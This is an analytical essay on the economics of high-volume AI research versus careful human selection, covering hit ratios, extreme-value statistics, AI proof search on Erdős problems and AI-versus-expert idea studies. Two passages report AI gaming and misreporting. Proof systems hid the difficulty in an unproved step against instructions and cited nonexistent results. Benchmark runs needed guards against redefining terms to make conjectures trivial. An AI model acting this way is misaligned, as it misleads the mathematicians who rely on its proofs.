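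Large-scale data show no sudden jump in either direction. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that, apart from changes in the popularity of certain words, most trends from before 2023 had continued. One exception was faster growth in the number of co-authors on computer science papers from Asia. But they tracked how scientists write and collaborate, not how many important discoveries they make, and their data end before most of the latest surge. Papers from 2026 have had little time to collect citations, and Kusumegi's data stop in June 2024, when the tools were much weaker than now.

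The arXiv cap may eventually provide a better test. Someone who used to submit four papers a month now has to pick two, unless co-authors submit the others. If authors can judge their own work, the papers they still submit should succeed more often than their earlier ones did, and the size of the increase would show how good the omitted papers were. A rise from 10 to 16 per cent, for example, would mean that the omitted half had been succeeding only 4 per cent of the time. If the rate stayed at 10 per cent, the omitted papers would have been as good as the rest, and the cap would be reducing the number of hits.

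## The arithmetic of many cheap attempts against a few chosen ones

A large batch of mostly bad research can be worth producing if it costs little and someone can find the good work in it. Simple arithmetic shows how little the batch must cost and how accurate the search must be. The costs, hit ratios and accuracies in the examples are invented unless they are attributed to a named study.

### The price of a hit

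Anyone who wants hits has to pay for the failures too. If every project costs the same to make and the same to check, then

cost per hit = (cost of making a project + cost of checking it) / hit ratio

Suppose a scientist spends $50,000 on each project and 5 per cent of them are hits. An AI system spends $20 on each project and 0.1 per cent are hits. If checking the results is free, the scientist spends an average of $1 million per hit and the AI system spends $20,000, one-fiftieth as much.

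But finding one hit takes 20 checks among the scientist's projects and 1,000 among the AI's, so the AI's advantage shrinks quickly as each check takes more work.

| Cost of checking one project | Scientist's cost per hit | AI's cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 | $1,002,000 | $120,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,020,000 | $1,020,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,100,000 | $5,020,000 |

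The two approaches break even when a check costs $1,000, perhaps a day of an expert's time. If the AI's projects were free, the break-even cost would rise only to $1,020, but doubling the AI's hit ratio to 0.2 per cent would raise it to about $2,060.

The cost of checking a claim depends on the field. A computer can verify a formal proof for very little money, while a claim about people or cells may need a new study. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, separates three things a reader has to judge about a claim in the social sciences: whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether it would hold up in new data. He expects AI to take over most of the work on coherence and testing soon. New data will still be slow and expensive to collect, so he thinks the bottleneck will move from producing research to deciding what to believe. Readers also lose a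 useful clue when studies become quick to produce, because a study that took a year showed that somebody thought the question was worth that much time.

### How good is the best attempt?

The cost per hit treats all hits as equally valuable, but one discovery can be worth more than a hundred ordinary successes. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue that most organisations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones. In their model, the quality of the idea a group ends up with depends on how many ideas it has, their average quality, how much that quality varies, and how well the group can tell which are good.

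Suppose for now that the group always recognises its best idea. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of the best of N independent attempts is

average + standard deviation × e(N)

where e(N) is a number that grows slowly with N. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for anything from 2 to 100 million attempts:

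e(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

The table compares the normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are much more common. The heavy-tailed distribution is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, so doubling the quality threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by four.

| Attempts | Normal: expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Heavy tail: typical best, as a multiple of the median attempt |
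|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 85 |

With a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is typically more than a third as far above the average as the best of 10,000. A producer with a lower average therefore finds it hard to catch up through volume. If the AI's average is two standard deviations below the scientist's, the best of its 10,000 attempts is about as good as the best of the scientist's 20. If its average is three standard deviations lower, the best of its 10,000 only matches the best of the scientist's three. Low variety has a similar effect. An AI with the same average as the scientist but half the spread needs 10,000 attempts to match the best of the scientist's 23.

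Counting hits can hide this problem. If the scientist's and the AI's projects have the same spread in quality, hit ratios of 5 per cent for the scientist and 0.1 per cent for the AI imply that the AI's average is about 1.45 standard deviations lower. The AI's 10,000 projects should contain 10 hits, the same number as 200 of the scientist's projects. But most of the AI's hits barely qualify, and its best project is only as good as the best of about 76 of the scientist's. The AI's projects would still cost much less, at $20 each or $200,000 in total, compared with $3.8 million for 76 of the scientist's.

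### Why the tail matters

With the heavy-tailed distribution, a hundredfold increase in attempts makes the typical best about ten times as good. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the general rule that the largest of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)), where α is the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the Pareto exponent. In this example α is 3, so the best grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts.

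The difference comes from how quickly better results become rarer. Under a normal distribution, results more than four standard deviations above the mean are 43 times rarer than results more than three above it, and results more than five above it are another 110 times rarer. Each further standard deviation therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by a larger factor. Under the Pareto distribution, a result twice as good always takes four times as many attempts, however good the current best is.

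Girotra and colleagues use a family of distributions that includes both kinds of tail, as well as distributions with a ceiling. They report that it fits data on ideas from real organisations reasonably well. Take the level that a single attempt has a 63 per cent chance of beating. When quality follows one of these distributions, the level that the best of n attempts has the same chance of beating is higher by

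σ × (n^ξ − 1) / ξ

where σ measures the spread of single attempts and ξ (xi) the shape of the tail. The spread changes too, from σ to σ × n^ξ, so it grows when the tail is heavy and shrinks when there is a ceiling. If ξ is 0.5, which corresponds to the Pareto example, 100 attempts raise the level by 18σ and 10,000 raise it by 198σ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes σ × ln n, which gives 4.6σ and 9.2σ. If ξ is −0.5, the gains are 1.8σ and 1.98σ, because the ceiling stays fixed at 2σ above the level for a single attempt. Someone trying to improve a method that already gets 99 per cent of cases right faces a ceiling like this, and no number of attempts will get past it.

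The tail also affects how many attempts are worth making. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) studies firms that test several product designs to find the most profitable one. It finds that the effect of cheaper tests depends on the shape of the tail and on the spread of profits relative to the cost of a test.

When ξ is zero, the expected gain from n tests is σ × ln n, so one more test adds about σ/n. A firm should stop when this equals the cost of a test, c, which happens at n = σ/c. If tests become ten times cheaper, the firm should run ten times as many and spend the same as before. If ξ is 0.5, it should run 100 times as many tests and spend ten times as much. If ξ is −0.5, it should run fewer than five times as many and spend less than half as much. A fall in the cost of research could therefore justify a much larger budget in one field and a smaller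 one in another.

### Picking the winner with imperfect judgement

In practice, nobody knows which of 10,000 papers is the best. Selection accuracy is the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. If scores and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and quality rises in a straight line with score on average), a candidate whose score is three standard deviations above average has an expected quality of three times the accuracy. The top scorer among N candidates therefore has an expected quality of

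average + standard deviation × accuracy × e(N)

| Candidates | Accuracy 0.35 | Accuracy 0.75 | Perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 | 2.89 | 3.85 |

The numbers in the table are standard deviations above the average candidate. A judge with an accuracy of 0.35 who picks from 1,000 candidates does about as well as a judge with an accuracy of 0.75 who picks from 10. The weaker judge would need about 15 million candidates to match the better judge's pick from 100.

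Accuracy multiplies e(N), so better judgement helps more when there are more candidates, and vice versa. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.28 standard deviations if the judge's accuracy is 0.75, 0.60 if it is 0.35, and nothing if the judge is guessing.

The candidate a judge scores highest is usually not the best one. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a judge with an accuracy of 0.25 picks the best of 10 candidates 18 per cent of the time and the best of 20 only 11 per cent. A judge needs an accuracy of about 0.91 to have an even chance of picking the best of 100. These low odds matter less than they seem to, because the expected quality of the pick still rises with the number of candidates.

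The top score also overstates the winner's quality. At an accuracy of 0.35, the winner of 1,000 attempts scores 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only 1.13 standard deviations above average. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, describe the same problem in finance, where researchers test many trading strategies on past data and report the best. They show how to correct the winner's apparent performance for the number of strategies tried. If an AI system runs 1,000 experiments and reports the most impressive result, that result needs the same correction.

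Girotra and colleagues' experiment shows how much poor selection can waste. They asked 44 product-design students, in groups of four, to think of new products for other students. Each student took part in two kinds of session. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, which the researchers call hybrid, members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. Each group then had five minutes to choose its five best ideas. At least 20 business students rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10.

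| | Hybrid | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

The hybrid groups had more ideas, and their best ones were much better. But the ideas they chose were about as good as their average idea, so the advantage disappeared. The correlation between the groups' own rankings and the raters' was below 0.2 in both arrangements. In a separate survey of how likely students were to buy each product, the hybrid groups' choices scored higher than the others, 4.95 to 4.63, but those scores were again almost the same as the averages for all ideas. The groups had only five minutes to choose, and scientists probably know more about their own projects than these students knew about the market.

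Drug discovery may be a much larger example. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and testing each one became much cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. They suggest that laboratory tests had become worse at predicting which molecules would work in patients. In their model, raising the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome by 0.1 can be worth more than screening 10 or even 100 times as many molecules.

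The formula for the top scorer gives a similar answer. With 1,000 candidates, raising a judge's accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as keeping it at 0.4 and increasing the number of candidates to about 22,000. This supports Scannell and Bosley's arithmetic but not their account of the drug industry's history. They offer the decline in the tests as a hypothesis, and other things changed in the industry over those 60 years.

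### When a rough test is good enough

Heavy tails can make accuracy less important. A test that is typically wrong by 10 points can't separate an idea worth 1 point from one worth 2, but it will rarely miss one worth 100. If most of the total value comes from ideas like that, many rough tests can be better than a few precise ones.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, worked out when many small tests are better than a few large ones. They considered a company that tests changes to its website on random groups of users and has a limited number of users to divide between the tests. If the distribution of the changes' true value has a thin tail, the company should run a few large tests, because a small one is unlikely to change its decision. If the tail is heavy enough, it should run many small tests.

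Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found it to be extremely heavy. Bing's engineers were filtering out some proposals before testing them. The researchers calculated that dropping this filter would allow 20 per cent more experiments and raise productivity almost in proportion.

This is probably the best case for trying everything, but the conditions were unusual. The average Bing test involved about 20 million users, the model assumed that producing ideas used no resources, and each test measured real results without bias. A referee who reads a paper has none of these advantages. If the referee's errors have a heavy tail, because some worthless papers look spectacular, the highest scores will mostly be mistakes.

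### Searching for rare hits

A fairly accurate screen can still produce a shortlist made up almost entirely of failures if hits are rare. Suppose a screen passes 90 per cent of hits and 5 per cent of failures. If it screens 2,000 of the scientist's projects, of which 5 per cent are hits, it passes 90 of the 100 hits and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so 49 per cent of the shortlist are hits. To find 90 hits among the AI's projects, it has to screen 100,000 of them, of which 100 are hits. It also passes 4,995 failures, so hits make up just under 2 per cent of the shortlist.

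The screen passes 90 per cent of hits and 5 per cent of failures, so it multiplies the odds of a hit by 0.9/0.05, or 18, whatever they were before. It turns odds of 1 to 19 for the scientist's projects into nearly 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 for the AI's into about 1 to 56. To make the AI's shortlist as good as the scientist's, a screen that still passed 90 per cent of hits could pass only about one failure in 1,050.

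A shortlist with 2 per cent hits is too poor to publish but still very useful to somebody who can check it. Suppose the screen costs $10 a project and every project on the shortlist gets a full check. The full check cost at which the AI and the scientist have the same cost per hit then rises from $1,000 to $19,800, even if the scientist's projects go through the same screen. The screen, though imperfect, helps the AI far more than free production would.

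A second screen of the same strength would raise the share of hits to about a quarter and keep 81 per cent of the original hits, if its errors differed from those of the first. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a test that mostly duplicates the previous one's results and predicts the final outcome poorly can even make the shortlist worse. Several mediocre tests are also a poor substitute for one good test. When a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes a tenth, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70.

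### When attempts repeat each other

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. An AI system that keeps returning to the same few ideas gains much less from making many attempts. The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that a repetitive batch is equivalent to. In the simplest case, if 1,000 projects consist of 50 ideas, each repeated 20 times, the effective number is 50.

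Partial similarity also has a large effect. Girotra and colleagues note that ideas which meet similar needs in similar ways tend to be of similar quality. Suppose that the quality of any two attempts in a batch has a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance comes from something they all share, such as a common assumption. The shared part raises or lowers the whole batch together, so only the other half helps the best attempt stand out. The expected best is then

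average + standard deviation × √(1 − 0.5) × e(N)

For 1,000 attempts this is 2.29 standard deviations above average, the same as for 56 independent attempts. For 10,000 attempts, the equivalent number of independent attempts is only about 187.

Repeating ideas doesn't change the expected number of hits, but it reduces the number of different discoveries among them. A thousand independent AI projects with a 0.1 per cent hit ratio have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one hit. If the thousand projects are instead 50 ideas, each repeated 20 times, the chance is only 5 per cent, and any hit appears 20 times.

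This raises the AI's production cost for each distinct hit from $20,000 to $400,000. If someone can remove the duplicates before checking, the AI matches the scientist when a check costs about $610. If every duplicate needs its own check, the AI matches the scientist only when a check costs about $30. Recognising duplicates can therefore be worth more than making the projects cheaper.

Finance researchers estimate the effective number of independent trials for a different reason, which is to correct the best strategy's result for luck. *Deflated Sharpe ratio* explains that trading strategies with overlapping features are not independent trials. A thousand near-identical strategies have fewer chances to produce a lucky winner than a thousand different ones, so the winner's result needs a smaller correction.

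Similar attempts can be useful when one improves on another. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* models the trade-off between testing designs all at once, which is faster, and testing them one after another, which takes fewer tests because each can inform the next. But building on an earlier idea doesn't guarantee a better one. In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, ideas that resembled the one before were no better on average than the others, and were worse on one of the two measures.

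### Combining volume with judgement

The AI's many attempts cost far less per hit than the scientist's few when a cheap check is almost always right. With a $1 check, each of the AI's hits costs $21,000, about a forty-eighth of what each of the scientist's costs. But if the only reliable check is a $50,000 laboratory study, the AI's hits cost $2.9 million each even with the $10 screen, compared with $1.2 million for the scientist's.

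Between these extremes, the best investment depends on what the operator already has. With 10 candidates and an accuracy of 0.35, doubling the number of candidates helps as much as raising accuracy to 0.42. With 1,000 candidates, doubling the number helps only as much as raising accuracy to 0.37. Someone who can already generate thousands of attempts should usually spend the next dollar on choosing between them, unless the tail is heavy or the attempts are repetitive.

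The operator can also combine volume with careful judgement. Suppose a scientist with an accuracy of 0.75 has time to assess only 20 ideas. If they chose from 20 ideas of their own, their choice would have an expected quality of 1.40 standard deviations above average. Now suppose an AI generates 1,000 ideas of the same average quality and variety, and picks 20 for the scientist to assess, with an accuracy of 0.35. If the AI and the scientist make unrelated mistakes, the scientist's final choice has an expected quality of about 2.1. If the scientist had assessed all 1,000, it would have been 2.4.

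Twenty careful assessments and a weak filter thus achieve most of what 1,000 careful assessments would. But if the AI's ideas are on average more than about 0.7 standard deviations worse than the scientist's, the scientist would do better to assess 20 ideas of their own.

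## AI search where a program can check the result

In mathematics and parts of computer science, a program can do most of the checking for a large batch of attempts, testing whether each result is correct or beats the best one so far. AI systems using these checkers have settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Some of their developers have published the failures along with the successes, so readers can calculate hit ratios and the price of a hit.

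### Propose, score and vary

Language models produce both good ideas and confidently stated nonsense. FunSearch was an early way around this problem. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as a method for building on only a model's "very best ideas". *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes it as an evolutionary procedure that pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that tests each suggestion.

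Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a more developed version. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and usually writes the evaluator. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. The language model "mutates" some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best of those become the starting points for the next round. For example, if the task were to spread 50 points as evenly as possible over a sphere, the evaluator could measure the distance between the two closest points.

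AlphaEvolve's developers wrote in 2025 that FunSearch had used millions of language model samples, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. If a run yields one good result, the hit ratio per candidate is between one in a few thousand and one in several million. But the candidates are not independent attempts, because the winning program descends from earlier ones that scored well but were not good enough. This search is close to a literal version of Campbell's blind variation and selective retention, and improvements accumulate from draft to draft, as Gabora said they do in human work.

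A proof is harder to improve by small steps, because it is either right or wrong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus deals with this. The user states a theorem in Lean, a computer language in which a program can verify every logical step, and leaves a placeholder for the proof. A language model fills in part of the proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. In the fullest version of the system, a cheaper model also compares unfinished proofs and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. The search uses these ratings to choose which proofs to develop.

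Tsoukalas and colleagues found two common faults in the most promising failed attempts. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that reworded the theorem, even when told not to. It also relied on "established results" that didn't exist. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, which a tired referee might miss in a long proof.

### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at almost every stage.

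Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so no program could check them with certainty. A language model screened them first and left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians then reviewed these and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 12 too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. The other 63 were mathematically correct, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, five pointed to a solution already in the literature, three rediscovered one, and five were new. Two of the new results solved a whole problem and three solved part of one.

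| Definition of a hit | Hits | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mathematics | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct, and answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| New, in whole or in part | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Worth a research paper on its own | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Anyone quoting a hit ratio for this run could therefore choose a figure from 31.5 per cent down to zero. The last row depends on the judgement of Feng and colleagues' experts, who thought some of the five were at the level of exercises for graduate students. One of them, problem 1051, later grew into a research paper after more work by mathematicians and AI. Even the count of new results is uncertain. It was nine before the final literature search, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of problems that Aletheia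 solved autonomously at four.

Without the verifier, people would have had to assess 140 answers for each new result instead of 42. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so some of them may have been good.

A proof checker could have removed the 137 flawed answers, but Feng and colleagues point out that it would not have helped with their longest and hardest step, which was finding out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the problems, apparently without its authors realizing they had solved it.

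### The price of a hit with a proof checker

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements from Erdős's problems that volunteers had already translated into Lean. It proved nine, or 2.5 per cent. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9 per cent) from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

Each of the nine proofs cost a few hundred dollars in computing, but Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this figure leaves out the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, each success would have cost nearly $12,000. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four of Erdős's problems as unambiguously resolved by the nine proofs, because several of the statements were variants or parts of a problem.

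Adamczewski and Bloom ran a cleaner test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, aiming for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean would accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models, including an earlier OpenAI model and two from Anthropic, settled none.

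Two hits in 68 attempts is a hit ratio of 3 per cent, at about $10,000 per hit, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a couple of months. Such a low ratio is tolerable because checking an attempt with Lean costs almost nothing, and nobody had to read the 66 failures. By contrast, First Proof, a test that relies on human grading, needed a pool of thirty expert referees for 39 submissions.

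It isn't quite zero, since somebody first has to state each problem correctly in Lean. Bloom reviewed all the statements that a computer had translated for the test. Translation errors can be subtle, and AlphaProof Nexus at first proved versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong notion of density. A proof attempt can also fail because it relies on a standard theorem that nobody has yet put into Lean, which the AI then has to prove too. The 3 per cent may therefore understate what GPT-6 Astra can do.

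The checker must also withstand cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom ran theirs in isolation and blocked a list of tricks, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. This matters more as volume grows, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of attempts will tend to find any loophole.

### Trying again

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it settled five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The average cost per settled conjecture rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000, and the three extra ones averaged over $60,000 each. This difference between average and marginal cost corresponds to the gap between average and marginal hit ratios.

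| Conjectures | Completed attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Problem 548 | 3 | 1 |
| Problem 571 | 3 | 1 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 172 | 0 |

The overall success rate in the table is 7 per cent, but hardly any of the conjectures seems to have had a 7 per cent chance per attempt. Problem 74 was solved every time, for as little as $47, while 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. Repeated attempts at one problem use the same model and much the same knowledge, so they amount to fewer independent attempts than the count suggests. Extra attempts did help with problems 548 and 571, which might have looked hopeless after one failure. But for most of the list, the money would have been better spent on a different problem or saved for a better model.

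The attempts varied, though. On first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs in problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs in problem 126.

### The large results of late 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and columns, takes about n^2.25 steps. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, this refutes a long-standing conjecture that multiplying such tables takes hardly longer than writing them down.

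The proof also contained a second major result. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that on the way to the exponent the model had proved a new lower limit on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had sought such a limit since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the result, and two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication. A checker can verify every line of a proof without identifying which lines are important.

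In early December Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted a proof of one case of the 1984 Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails, and the class group measures how badly. The conjecture predicts the statistics of these groups. The new proof covers imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. It shows that, on average, exactly two elements of the class group return to the starting point when combined with themselves five times. Mathematicians had known the corresponding result for three since 1971 but had made little progress on five. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) credits the arguments to Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4, which Pagano guided.

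The hit ratios behind both results are unknown, and so are the costs. Either result could be the one success among thousands of expensive failures, or it could have taken only a handful of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao on this problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that an announced solution is a numerator without a denominator. These proofs show what AI can now do at its best, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

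### More than brute force

A low hit ratio is workable when results are easy to check, but the evidence from mathematics suggests that the range of ideas a model can reach matters at least as much as the number of times it tries. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put smaller language models into the same loop, those models proved none of the nine Erdős statements that the larger model had proved. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, four strong models with the same budget as GPT-6 Astra solved nothing.

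Some successes needed only a few attempts per problem, far fewer than a million. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, this took a "straightforward query to a chatbot". For an earlier set of research problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that some answers were the best of "a few attempts", chosen by human judgement. These descriptions don't give an exact count, and OpenAI may have tried the same query on many other problems without success.

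Hit ratios are also rising quickly. In December 2025, Aletheia produced nothing worth a paper of its own from 700 problems. About nine months later, GPT-6 Astra settled two of 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and apparent difficulty. The comparison is rough because the systems, budgets and checking methods differ, but an AI hit ratio from even a year ago is probably a poor guide to the present one.

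### Who chose the problems

In nearly all these cases, people had decided which questions were worth answering long before the AI systems began work. Erdős posed the problems, Bloom collected them and selected 68, and generations of computer scientists had made the matrix exponent famous. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

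The filter affects how much a hit is worth. AlphaProof Nexus had a much higher hit ratio on the integer-sequence conjectures than on the Erdős statements, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the mathematical significance of those conjectures as uncertain. An AI operator could get an impressive hit ratio by choosing unimportant problems.

Even when a problem is famous, people may have to work out what to ask the AI for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering which goals and hidden constraints would lead it to valid solutions. A program computed the final score, but people had repeatedly changed what that program measured.

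Some programs, however, find or pose problems themselves. AutoMath, a publicly available program, searches for open problems, queues the candidates and attempts some of them. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) presents one of its results, an exact value in Ramsey theory, which studies how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about graphs that another program, Graffiti, had posed in 1996. These cases suggest that machines could eventually supply both the questions and the answers. They don't yet show that machines have much research taste, meaning skill in judging which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. AutoMath picks from problems that are already open, and a conjecture that went unproved for 30 years may not have interested many people.

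Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them.

### Is a solved problem still a hit?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted their statement as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of conceptual understanding.

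Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of growing understanding because a person's solution almost always brought new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying them, until a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. If AI can produce solutions without that process, the number of solved problems may grow much faster than understanding does. The medallists fear that the mass production of true-or-false verdicts could even "destroy fertile ground", since solved problems are no longer available for training students or prompting new ideas.

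Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that these objections will seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed many times. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks that needing a whole community to interpret an AI's proof would be nothing new and not necessarily a fault.

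Some AI proofs contain ideas that people value. Nature (2026) reports that an amateur using ChatGPT obtained a solution to Erdős problem 1196 whose approach surprised specialists. Bloom found a more natural way to view the disproof in problem 1 while trying to understand it. Shpilka (2026) wrote an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* within weeks after the faster method appeared. But AI proofs can be slow to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof extending his own work is correct, but he calls the published reasoning "opaque" and expects to need time to digest it.

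Mathematics is close to ideal for cheap, high-volume research if a hit means a settled question. If a hit means an idea that other people understand and use, Lean does only the first part of the checking, and an expert needs weeks or months to do the rest. Specialists will gladly spend that time on the matrix exponent but are much less likely to spend it on 44 conjectures about integer sequences.

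## How good and how varied AI-generated research is

An operator who relies on volume needs to know the AI's hit ratio and how varied its attempts are. In most of science, people have to read a piece of research, and often try out its ideas, before they know how good it is. They can't use a proof checker to find out whether a new way of training language models is useful or whether a study of unemployment benefits is convincing. Measurements of AI research in these fields are therefore slower, smaller and more open to dispute than in mathematics.

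### Ideas before and after someone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one project proposal each within ten days. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. Another program rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

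The AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the researchers' averaged 4.84. The AI's scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 versus 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 versus 4.68), but chance could easily explain those two differences.

The researchers' proposals were fairly ordinary by their own standards. On average, they placed them in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on, and 37 of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot. The AI system generated thousands of ideas and submitted the ones it ranked highest, although its ranking was little better than chance.

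In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 ideas from experts and 24 from the AI. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic of their choice, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas: proposal | Experts' ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
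|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the experts' on all four measures, and these differences were statistically significant. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference is not statistically significant. Regression to the mean may explain a small part of the AI ideas' fall, at most about half a point out of two. The 24 AI ideas had scored 5.4 overall as proposals, whereas the AI's top-ranked ideas in the original study averaged 4.8 and a set that a person picked from its output averaged 5.3.

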